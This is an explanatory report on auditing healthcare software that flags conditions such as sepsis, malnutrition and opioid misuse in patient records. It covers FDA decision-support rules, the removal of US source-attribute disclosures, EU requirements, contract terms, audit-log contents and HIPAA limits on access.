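# Auditing healthcare AI that flags conditions in patient records

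## How software flags conditions in records, and what a clinician may be unable to see

Hospitals, clinics and health insurers use software that searches patient records for signs of illness. When it finds them, it displays a message, called a flag, that the patient may have a particular condition, such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), malnutrition or opioid misuse. A flag is not a diagnosis, so a clinician (any doctor, nurse or other professional who treats the patient) still has to judge whether the patient has the condition. The clinician often has little information for assessing the flag.

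In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive software inside their record systems, up from 66% in 2023, according to ONC, the federal office for health information technology. About half of hospitals answered the survey behind the 2024 figure, which includes tools unrelated to illness, such as those that predict missed appointments. Of the hospitals with predictive software, though, about nine in ten used it to predict how inpatients' health would develop. In the same survey, 31.5% of hospitals had text-generating AI in their record systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. The survey data are from mid-2024, and both kinds of software are probably more common now.

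Several people and organizations influence a flag before it reaches the clinician. The tool's developer is usually the company that supplies the hospital's record system. ONC found that 80% of the hospitals with predictive software had some from that company, while about half had tools from other firms and half had built some themselves. The hospital decides which flags to switch on, how sensitive to make them and who gets them. Insurers pay for the care, and some also run flagging tools. A compliance officer, whose job is to make sure the hospital or insurer follows the law and billing rules, may have to account for thousands of flags that somebody else accepted.

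All of them have reason to worry about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. It can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice or to miss a condition because the software did not mention it.

### What the record contains

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software and data in which a care provider keeps notes, results, prescriptions and diagnoses. Flagging tools can easily use some of this information but can barely use other parts.

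Coded data is the easiest for software to read. When a doctor picks a diagnosis or a drug from a menu, the EHR stores a standard code, and a program can look for that code without interpreting any language. The problem list, a running list of the patient's relevant past and present diagnoses, is usually coded this way. Test results and vital signs such as blood pressure are nearly as easy to read, since each is a number with a unit and a time.

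Free-text notes are harder for software to interpret than coded fields. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis tool at UC San Diego that draws on four types of note: the emergency doctor's note, the "history and physical" from the first examination, later progress notes, and radiologists' reports on scans. Notes contain information that coded fields have no room for, such as a doctor's suspicion of an infection or the reason for ruling one out. They also repeat a lot because staff copy old text into new notes, so a finding from Monday may reappear under Thursday's date.

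Scanned documents, such as a faxed letter from another hospital, are pictures of text. A tool that works on text cannot use them unless a program first converts the pictures into characters. Without that conversion, a clinician who opens the scan may have information that the tool did not use in producing the flag.

When a flag comes with support from the record, that support is useful if it is an evidence passage, meaning the exact text or value with its date and author. "Creatinine 1.9 mg/dL, 3 March, 06:10, hospital laboratory" is an evidence passage, but "abnormal kidney function" is not, because nobody can look it up.

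### From record to screen

The simplest way to produce a flag is with a fixed rule, which a person writes and the software checks against the record. For example, a rule for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, can use creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. Guidelines accept a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours as grounds for the diagnosis. To apply this guideline criterion, the software subtracts the lowest value from the previous 48 hours from each new value the laboratory files, and displays "possible acute kidney injury" if the difference is at least 0.3 mg/dL. A clinician can check the flag by doing the same subtraction with the values in the record.

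Emergency departments also use rules to look for diagnoses they missed. One rule flags every patient who returned within 72 hours and then needed admission. Rules of this type have a low positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct), according to *Screening for Emergency Department Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (2026). People return to hospital for many reasons besides a missed diagnosis.

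A statistical risk score uses a calculation instead of a written condition. Its developers fit a model to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, giving most weight to the values that best predicted those outcomes. The model then turns a new patient's values into one number. The 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey use one such score, the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary product of the EHR company Epic. It estimates a patient's risk of rapid decline but doesn't identify a disease. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age.

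Software needs a cut-off to turn a score into an alert. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a committee at the group's main hospital found the alerts oversensitive at first, then settled on three bands: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59, and red from 60. The committee also chose to send alerts to the rapid response team rather than the bedside nurse or the attending doctor. These choices are not part of the model, so another hospital could run the same score with a cut-off of 50 and get many more flags.

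After the rollout, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of their stays that included a call to the rapid response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. The study compares patients before and after the rollout, and the researchers credit staff training and the alerts together, so the result does not show how much of the change was due to the score.

Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, make it possible to use the notes as well. The San Diego tool, COMPOSER-LLM, is a good example of how many steps can lie behind one line on a screen:

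1. Every hour, an older model calculates a sepsis risk between 0 and 1 from the patient's results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and drugs.
2. Above 0.75 an alert goes out, whatever the notes contain. Below 0.5 nothing happens.
3. Between those values, the software cuts the notes into chunks of several hundred words. For each of about 50 signs, such as fever or low urine output, it retrieves the five chunks that most resemble the query.
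4. A language model answers yes or no for each sign, with a short justification. It runs three times, and the majority answer counts.
5. A calculator ranks 19 conditions, severe sepsis among them, by how well they fit the signs. For a condition D the formula is P(D | signs) = P(D) × P(sign 1 | D) × P(sign 2 | D) × … ÷ P(signs). In words: how common the condition is, times how often it produces each sign present, divided by how common that set of signs is overall.
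6. If severe sepsis is among the top five, and the model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection, the software writes the result to the EHR. This triggers an advisory to the nurse that the patient is at risk of severe sepsis.

The multiplication in step 5 is exact only if the signs are unrelated once the condition is given. This is a simplification, because fever and a fast pulse tend to occur together.

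On past records, the extra steps raised the positive predictive value from 22.6% to 52.9%, while the tool still found about 72% of sepsis cases. When Shashikumar and colleagues instead asked the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis, it found only 34.4% of cases. The 52.9% may be too high, because an alert in the middle band goes out if sepsis ranks anywhere in the top five, but the study's stated scoring policy counted an alert on a patient without sepsis as a false positive only if sepsis ranked first. However, two doctors from the study team reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, which a doctor would want to know about anyway. The live test, in two emergency departments from May 2024, ran in silent mode, so nurses never saw the advisory and how they would have responded is unknown.

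Afshar, Resnik and colleagues describe a simpler note-reading tool at the University of Wisconsin, a neural network trained for the single task of checking hospitalized adults' notes for signs of opioid use disorder. When a clinician opens the chart of a patient with a high score, a box appears with the words "This patient is at High Risk for Opioid Misuse". According to UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*, the alert recommends an addiction consultation and monitoring for withdrawal. The clinician can dismiss the alert.

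### Alerts about care and prompts about documentation

Any of these methods can serve two different purposes. One is to alert someone who can act to an illness that is developing or that staff have missed. At Duke University Hospital, a tool that flags deterioration notifies the charge nurse of a response team. It went live in May 2025 and by mid-April 2026 had produced 3,966 notifications about 1,437 hospital stays, nearly three per stay, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. At Parkland Health in Dallas, a language model searches radiology reports for follow-up scans that the radiologist recommended. In 10,000 reports, it found about six times as many as the existing manual system, according to Morton in *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations*.

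A clinician who accepts this type of flag acts on it, for example by examining the patient, ordering a test or starting antibiotics. If the flag is wrong, the patient may get unnecessary treatment. But the alert does not by itself add a diagnosis to the record.

The other purpose is to get a diagnosis written down. Here the flag goes to the treating clinician, during or after the visit, or to a coder, who translates the chart into billing codes. AHIMA and ACDIS, two US professional bodies for this work, set the standard for such prompts in *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026). They define a query as any prompt, nudge or alert that presents a specific diagnosis to a clinician in connection with a specific patient's visit, whatever the vendor calls it. Software that only displays reference information does not count. Read literally, the definition includes a sepsis alert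 addressed to a doctor, and AHIMA and ACDIS advise hospitals to treat doubtful cases as queries.

Once the responsible clinician has confirmed a diagnosis by properly answering a compliant query, and the answer is in the permanent record, a coder may assign the code based on that answer alone. The clinician doesn't need to repeat the diagnosis elsewhere. The code then goes on the bill, and later clinicians may find the condition on the patient's problem list.

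Insurers have a financial interest in flagging conditions because, under risk adjustment, the government pays private Medicare plans more for patients with more diagnoses or more serious ones on record. Humana offers doctors reports on their patients' "unreported chronic conditions" and "clinically inferred conditions". Becker's Payer Issues' *Sickness scores surged for UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage patients*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that software at UnitedHealth, the largest seller of such plans, suggests diagnoses that the company's physicians must address before they can complete a visit. Former company physicians told the newspaper that the suggestions were often obscure or poorly supported.

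A wrong entry can be hard to remove. Senate staff who reviewed UnitedHealth's internal documents gave the example of an alcohol dependence diagnosis that the software fills in automatically. If the clinician does not replace it, it could stay with the patient permanently, because the company's guidance turns a history of dependence into "alcohol dependence, in remission", according to *Grassley Report Details UnitedHealth’s Record of Appearing to Game the Medicare Advantage*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. The staff did not accuse the company of wrongdoing, and UnitedHealth disagreed with their characterizations, KFF Health News noted.

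Some flags serve both purposes. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital group, has introduced a HealthLeap tool that checks every adult inpatient's chart daily and alerts care teams to patients at risk of malnutrition. Pennic (2026) reports in *Houston Methodist Partners with HealthLeap to Launch AI-Driven Clinical Screening Platform* that the partners will measure both length of stay and the accuracy of documentation. A dietitian who acts on the flag may get the patient to eat better, and a doctor who then records malnutrition adds a diagnosis that can change what the hospital earns. The argument for the tool, as Pennic gives it, is that 30% to 50% of inpatients are at risk of inadequate nutrition but only about 9% get a diagnosis. The difference is not a count of missed cases, because a patient at risk of malnutrition may not have it.

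### What may be out of sight

A clinician who wants to check a flag may be unable to see which data points the software used, how they led to the flag, or how the developer built and tested the tool. Learning one of these does not tell the clinician the others. Sometimes the developer keeps the information secret, and sometimes the hospital leaves it off the screen to keep the message short.

If the San Diego tool displayed every passage behind its yes answers, a doctor might see a temperature of 38.9°C, a productive cough and "possible pneumonia", and could confirm each one against the notes. The doctor would still not know that sepsis had ranked fifth on the list, behind influenza and three other conditions, that fifth place was enough for an alert, or how often such alerts are right. For a patient with a score above 0.75, the tool would have no passages to display, because no alert at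 that level depends on the notes.

Anyone can read the kidney rule's full logic. But if the message is only "possible acute kidney injury", the doctor cannot tell which two creatinine values the software compared. The lower one might date from just after dialysis, which temporarily lowers creatinine, and then the rise means little. To learn the rule's error rate, the hospital has to look up what happened to a sample of the patients the rule flagged.

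Facts about how a tool was built and tested are least useful for assessing an individual patient. US certification rules have required developers of certified EHR software to show users 31 such facts about a predictive tool, known as source attributes, including details of the training data and the results of outside validation. A nurse could read all 31 and learn that half of a tool's alerts are false, but still not know whether a particular alert is false or which blood test triggered it. Michael Craige, who runs a company called Precoh, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* that the disclosures were meant mainly for purchasing staff, quality committees and compliance officers rather than bedside clinicians. He says these groups need them to compare products before the hospital buys one and to audit it afterwards.

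## What to obtain from the developer before the tool is used

EHR developers must show users the 31 source attributes of a predictive tool only until December 28, 2026. From then on, a hospital that wants these facts must get the developer to agree to provide them, which is easiest before signing a contract. Medical device law also puts duties on developers, but it covers only some of the software that flags conditions, and the US regulator recommends rather than requires most of what it asks developers to show.

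### When decision support counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one if its developer intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations. FDA explains how it reads the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that it issued on January 6 and reissued with a minor correction on January 29. The later text is available in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript. CDS escapes device regulation only if its intended use meets all four of these criteria:

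1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
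4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

Some common flags fail at least one criterion. In one of its examples, FDA treats a program that searches patient information for sepsis or stroke and alerts a clinician as a device, because the alarm gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision. The San Diego sepsis tool fits that description. Another example is a program that analyzes hourly pulse and oxygen readings from the EHR for signs that a patient is getting worse. FDA regards repeated measurements like these as a pattern, so this program fails the first criterion as well. The frequently updated deterioration score at RWJBarnabas looks similar.

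The kidney rule is harder to classify. FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information, but it treats a day's series of troponin tests, which measure damage to the heart muscle, as a pattern when software uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack. A comparison of two creatinine values within 48 hours falls between these examples. FDA acknowledges a continuum, and a developer could defend either classification.

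A hospital should ask the developer to state in writing, for each flag, whether it considers the software a device. If not, the developer should explain how the software meets each criterion for not being a device. If so, the developer should identify the FDA authorization that covers it or explain why it believes none is needed. The guidance explains when software is a device but not which requirements then apply, so a developer's statement that its software is a device doesn't show that FDA has reviewed it.

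### What a clinician must be able to review

The fourth criterion decides how much a clinician can learn about the reasons for a flag. To meet it, FDA recommends that developers provide the following in plain language:

- The purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for.
- The inputs: which medical information the software needs, how staff should obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
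- The logic: the general method behind the recommendation, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning.
- The data behind the method, in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether it represents their own patients and whether the developer kept the data for building the tool separate from the data for validating it.
- The results of clinical validation studies, including any groups of patients in whom performance varies widely or nobody has tested it.
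- Relevant facts about the individual patient, together with what is unknown, such as a missing, corrupted or unexpected value.
- The sources, for example a clinical guideline with its date or version.

Developers can put most of this information in the labeling, which is the manual and other material that comes with the product. The only information FDA expects in the software's output is the facts about the individual patient, including any missing data. A nurse who sees a flag may therefore see none of the validation results, even if the developer has followed every recommendation. The hospital has to make sure the labeling reaches the people who review flags.

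FDA wants adequate background information even when the software is complex or proprietary, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to omit the basis for its output. FDA also warns against information overload and suggests showing the facts most important to the decision first, with more detail available. It says developers may in some cases need to test with users whether the design works, and a hospital can ask for the results.

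One of FDA's examples of exempt software recommends treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the guideline it applies, describes how the patient's information matches the guideline's criteria for each treatment, and indicates whether any expected input was missing from the record. To check a flag, a clinician needs an evidence passage for each guideline criterion, and this example comes close to providing that. FDA does not ask for the author and date of every passage, so a hospital that wants them would have to request them from the developer.

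By contrast, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, its use is not urgent, and its labeling explains its purpose. But the clinician can't tell which information from the record or the radiologist's report it considers, how independent the validation data were, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. An opioid alert that showed only that the patient was at high risk would fail for the same reasons, unless the screen or the labeling supplied the missing information.

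Developers may depart from these specifics as long as the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation, which the statute requires. A hospital that wants a particular item, such as the version of a guideline, should put it in the contract instead of assuming that FDA requires it.

### What FDA says about automation bias

FDA counts both following incorrect advice (commission) and failing to act without a prompt (omission) as automation bias. It says the bias increases in urgent situations because the clinician lacks time to consider other information properly. For the same reason, FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion, no matter how much information the software shows. FDA also considers how much of the task the software automates.

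The guidance contains little evidence for these statements. Its only citation on automation bias is a 2004 conference paper by M.L. Cummings about time-critical decision support, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. FDA presents no data from its own monitoring of CDS, such as a count of clinicians who followed a wrong alert. FDA says its recommendations on software and labeling draw on its experience evaluating CDS products, but evaluating a product is different from observing how clinicians use it.

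The exemption also assumes that a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation will rely on their own judgment. FDA cites no study that tests this. This matters to a compliance officer because a tool can display everything FDA recommends without clinicians ever looking at it.

### What changed from 2022 to 2026

The main relaxation is for software that gives a single answer. Under the 2022 guidance, a risk score for a named disease counted as a specific diagnostic output and so failed the third criterion. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out that the 2026 text more explicitly permits single recommendations. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

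For example, FDA would not regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart attacks and similar events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same program if the prediction covered the next 24 hours. FDA would also not regulate a program that suggests a single diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when the alternatives are highly improbable, as long as a clinician reviews and finalizes the result.

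Such software is still legally a device, and FDA could change its enforcement policy by revising the guidance. The policy also depends on the software meeting the fourth criterion, so a developer relying on the policy must be able to show how a clinician can review the basis for the single answer. Hospitals should ask for that explanation.

FDA also changed how it treats urgent decisions, but with less effect. According to the National Law Review, the agency removed most of the language that made time-critical software automatically fail the third criterion, and added time pressure and the level of automation to its discussion of the fourth. The January 6 text still contained at least one reference to time-critical software under the third criterion, possibly by oversight. In the January 29 version, FDA deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to match the update. FDA still lists sepsis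 alarms as device software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, which seems right for tools of this kind.

### Billing and coding software

The four criteria do not apply to software that only does billing, because the same statute separately exempts administrative software, including programs that process claims or billing information. A program that translates a finished chart into billing codes can qualify for that exemption, in which case device law does not require its developer to let anyone review the basis for a code.

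It is less clear whether prompts that suggest a diagnosis to a doctor are device functions. FDA's guidance gives no example of a prompt intended to improve documentation. The malnutrition tool at Houston Methodist is hard to classify because it serves both care and documentation. When only some of a product's functions are device functions, FDA assesses those under a separate policy. Selling a diagnostic alert together with coding software doesn't by itself make the alert administrative.

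A hospital should ask who receives each prompt and what the developer expects that person to do. If the developer expects a doctor to consider whether the patient has a condition, the hospital has good reason to ask for everything on FDA's list, whatever the developer calls the product. Purely administrative tools deserve as much attention in the contract, because their errors can go straight onto a bill and the hospital gets no information about the tools through device law.

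### The 31 source attributes and their removal

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created the source attributes in its HTI-1 rule, announced in December 2023. Developers had until December 31, 2024 to comply, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). They had to describe each attribute in plain language and make it available on screen or through a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the result to a nutrition label, and many in the industry call it a model card.

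The attributes answer several groups of questions about a predictive tool:

- Who developed it and who paid for the work, and what does its output mean?
- For which patients, users and decisions did the developer intend it, and which uses should a hospital avoid?
- Which patients did the training data include, how well do they represent the patients who will encounter the tool, and does it use facts such as race or age?
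- What did the developer do to make the tool fair?
- Who validated it on outside data, and how?
- How well did it perform, both on the developer's test data and elsewhere?
- How often will someone monitor it, update it and correct problems?

The HHS rule had wide reach because certified software supported care at more than 96% of US hospitals (HHS, 2023). It defined a predictive tool as one that derives relationships from training data (Mintz, *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), so it did not require the 31 attributes for a fixed rule such as the one for kidney injury. It also did not require them for tools that a hospital built itself or bought separately from its EHR. Developers could mark some attributes, including outside validation, as unavailable, so a hospital that copies the old list into a contract should decide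 for which attributes it will not accept "unavailable" as an answer.

ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification program, finalized the removal of the source attributes on October 26, 2026, in a rule known as HTI-5. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, except for three instructions that take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. In its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, ONC had scheduled the decision-support change for the rule's effective date, so the December date applies to the removal of the attributes. Hospitals that already use a predictive tool should save a copy of its attributes before then.

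HTI-5 also stops requiring developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists both removals, along with the removal of the duty to keep the attributes and risk practices up to date. The decision-support criterion stays in the program in a revised form, which mainly covers functions such as letting authorized staff select decision-support tools and switch them on. These functions are useful to a hospital but don't show how a tool works or how often it is wrong.

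ONC proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and ultimately removed 14. The final rule was much less sweeping than the proposal (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*), but it still removed the source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. At the proposal stage, ONC had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*.

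HHS estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule and does not show how much the source attributes cost developers or hospitals.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters, including Michael Craige, argued that the real readers were the teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety. HHS was partly responsible for the argument about bedside use, because in 2023 it presented the attributes as information for "clinical users". If those users rarely opened them, the rule failed at that aim. But a committee can learn a lot from a document that no clinician opens during care, so ONC's point about bedside use doesn't answer the objection. How often committees benefited in this way is unclear, and Nonalgorithmic gives no figures.

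ONC's reliance on FDA is less convincing. FDA does not review CDS that meets the four criteria, and the 2026 guidance expanded the group of tools that FDA chooses not to regulate. Nonalgorithmic argues that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal protection left for those tools. That rule covers unequal treatment, so it would help little with a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone.

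### European rules

European law has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review. The EU's medical device regulation generally puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes normally need an assessment by an independent body. The EU AI Act of 2024 treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs such an assessment. A sepsis or opioid tool trained on past patients' records would therefore usually be high-risk, even if a doctor could check every input. The kidney rule would not be, because the Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

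The Act also lists high-risk uses unrelated to device law, including triage of emergency patients, decisions on eligibility for public health services, and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance. The last would cover an insurer that used AI to infer conditions from records and set premiums. Software that only suggests billing codes is usually neither a medical device nor on the list.

Under the Act, the developer of a high-risk system must supply instructions that cover its intended purpose, its accuracy, its known risks, the input data it needs and how to interpret its output. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of patients. The system must record events automatically, and the developer and the hospital must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The developer must also design the system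 so that a person can oversee it, disregard its output and stop it. The Act specifically requires that the people overseeing the system be able to stay aware of automation bias. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties are close to what FDA recommends and what the source attributes used to provide, but they are legally binding once they apply. The 2024 text set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses and August 2, 2027 for AI in medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. On that timetable, a European hospital that buys a tool in December 2026 can't yet use the Act to demand the information, but it can write the same duties into the contract and set its own date for them.

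### What to put in the contract

Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every update of the model. The same post advises hospitals to keep records of their own reviews, citing Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted prior authorization. In prior authorization, an insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. The software in Texas approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Detecting that change requires a record of both the software's answer and the final decision.

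A small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get everything in the table. If so, it should prioritize evidence passages, version numbers and access to the audit log, because it can't reconstruct these later. Performance matters just as much, but the hospital can measure it on its own patients if it has those three items.

| What the developer should provide | What an auditor can do with it |
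|---|---|
| A written statement for each flag of whether it is a device, exempt CDS or administrative software, with any FDA authorization | Check whether staff use the flag for the purpose the developer declared |
| A list of the data fields and types of note the software reads, and whether it can read scanned documents | Find out whether the software could have had access to the fact that would have prevented an error |
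| The logic in plain language, with all cut-offs and a record of who changed them | Distinguish a fault in the model from a setting that the hospital chose |
| The evidence passages for each flag, with date and author | Compare the flag with the original entry in the record |
| The name, version and date of each guideline, with the criteria the software applies | Judge the flag by the guideline that was current when the patient received care |
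| A notice when an expected input is missing or unusable | Tell a patient without signs of the condition from a patient without data |
| The source attributes, including outside validation and results for different groups of patients | Compare the performance the developer reported with the hospital's own results |
| The right to test the tool on the hospital's records before staff see any flags | Establish an error rate to compare with later ones |
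| Advance notice of every change to the model, its instructions or its guidelines, with a version number on each flag | Link each flag to the version that produced it, and see whether errors increased after an update |
| Access to the audit log in a format the hospital can export, including after the contract ends | Reconstruct what the software showed and what the clinician did next |
| Regular monitoring results and prompt reports of errors found at other hospitals | Find other patients whom the same error may have affected |
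| The developer's payment terms, including any fee that depends on the diagnoses recorded | Select flags for closer review where the developer gains from acceptance |

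## What the audit log should keep and who may open it

A contract can give a hospital access to the audit log, the stored record of what the software read and showed and what the user then did. That access is of little use if the log lacks the facts needed to reconstruct how a flag was produced. Hospitals already log who opened which chart and when, but those logs do not record the use of AI models, as Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI*. A fuller log contains more private information, and privacy law limits who may open it.

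### What to record for each flag

Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard format for recording every run of a model. Its nine fields cover the time and identifiers of the run, the model, the user, the patient, the inputs, the internal steps, the output people see, the outcome and any feedback. The software writes the first part of the record before the model answers and adds the rest later, so a record exists even if the run fails. An auditor of flags also needs a clinical guideline, but MedLog has no separate field for one.

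| What to record | What an auditor cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| The patient, the time and a unique number for each run | Which flag a complaint or bill refers to, and whether the software ran at all |
| The version of the software, the model and the prompt (a language model's instructions), with the cut-offs in force | Whether an error came from the model, its instructions or a hospital setting |
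| The record contents available at that moment, with the time of each value | Whether the fact that disproves the flag was already in the record |
| The passages the software retrieved | Whether it missed the relevant passage or misread it |
| Intermediate results, such as scores, yes/no answers and rankings | Which step went wrong |
| The guideline's name, version and criteria | Whether the flag was wrong at the time or only looks wrong under a newer guideline |
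| What the screen showed, including any notice of missing data | Whether the clinician could have noticed the error |
| Who received the flag, what they opened and did, and when | Whether anyone saw the flag, and whether they checked it before accepting it |
| Later results and corrections | Whether the flag was right |

The record contents the software read are easy to lose because the EHR keeps changing. Suppose the kidney rule compares creatinine values of 1.4 and 1.9 mg/dL and displays a flag, and an hour later the laboratory corrects the second value to 1.5. An auditor who opens the chart the following month sees a rise of 0.1 and no reason for the flag. The auditor can tell that the software correctly applied the rule to a wrong result only if the log has a copy of the original value or the EHR keeps superseded values.

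The age of each value can matter as much as the value itself. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues logged the predictions of a tool that estimates the risk of circulatory failure in intensive care, partly from lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when circulation fails. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The low score could have reassured a doctor even though nobody had tested the patient's lactate for almost a day. Earlier tests on past records had suggested only a minor effect, because they excluded periods with missing measurements.

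Scores that low would probably not trigger an alert, so a log limited to flags would not have shown the problem. To investigate conditions the software failed to flag, a hospital needs at least a short entry for every run.

The log should also record how staff responded to each alert. In a small Vietnamese trial of a tool that tracks tetanus, the tool issued five alerts about one patient in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Staff dismissed each alert or marked it as uncertain. Five alerts are too few to say how often this happens, but with only the alert times, nobody could have told whether staff had rejected the warnings or never seen them.

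To link an action to a person, the hospital has to know who was using the software. *Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question* (Balonis, 2026) describes hospitals that connect AI tools to patient records through a shared account, so the log shows the account but not the person. Half of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by Balonis's company, Kiteworks, said they could not produce a complete record of AI data access within one business day. Kiteworks sells data security software, and the respondents assessed themselves.

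### Why running the software again may give a different answer

A hospital that keeps only a minimal log may not be able to answer later questions by rerunning the software, because the inputs and the software both change. Doctors sign notes late, laboratories correct results, and developers update or withdraw models. Rerunning works for a fixed rule if the hospital has kept the rule and the values it compared, and it normally works for a statistical risk score given the same version and inputs.

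Language models can give different answers even when nothing has changed, because they usually choose each word partly at random. Small numerical differences between runs can alter an answer even with that randomness switched off. At UC San Diego, Noori and colleagues logged a language model that answered questions for the hospital's sepsis quality reports. Repeated answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 100% on whether the patient was pregnant, but 88.4% on severe sepsis and 86.4% on infection. The model gave conflicting answers at least once for 36.6% of patients when asked whether a note showed that the patient had already left the hospital.

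Majority voting, which the San Diego sepsis alert also uses, reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. If a model answers yes with probability p, the majority of three independent runs is yes with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.9, this probability is 0.972, and two such majority votes would disagree about 5% of the time. For p = 0.6, it is 0.648, and they would disagree about 46% of the time. The alert depends on about 50 such questions, so a rerun may well produce a different set of signs and a different ranking.

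An auditor can still measure how stable a flag is by rerunning the software. If the hospital has saved the inputs and the model version, the auditor can run that version on the same inputs 20 times and count how often the flag appears. But only the log can show whether the software raised the flag at the time.

### What HIPAA allows

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule applies to insurers and nearly all hospitals and clinics, and lets them use identifiable patient information without the patient's permission for treatment, payment and "health care operations". These operations include auditing, fraud detection and compliance programs. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also includes evaluating practitioners' performance, so a hospital may study how its doctors respond to flags.

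An auditor may not look at everything. Under the minimum necessary rule, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit the information it uses, discloses or requests to what it needs for the purpose. Accountable's *45 CFR 164.502 Explained*, a compliance company's guide, confirms that the rule applies to operations. The regulation's text, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *164.502 Uses and disclosures of protected health information*, exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment and a provider's requests for that purpose. This exemption covers a doctor who asks another hospital for records to assess a sepsis flag, but not a compliance officer who later reviews the same flag.

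The exception does not mention the hospital's own staff using records they already hold. For them, the hospital must decide which information each role needs. It may give treating clinicians or auditors the whole chart if its policy explains why they need it. An audit of kidney flags might start with creatinine values, their times and any dialysis, but exclude psychiatric notes. If the auditor also wants to check whether the chart contained evidence against a flag, that extract will be too narrow, and the hospital can justify access to full charts for a sample of patients rather than all of them.

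HHS requires individual review of outside requests that are not routine. It also allows a hospital to rely on a public official's statement that a request is for the minimum necessary information, if doing so is reasonable. In 2021 HHS proposed exempting care coordination for individual patients from the minimum necessary rule (Hooper Lundy, *HIPAA Proposed Rule Removing Barriers to Care Coordination*). That exemption would not cover an audit of thousands of flags.

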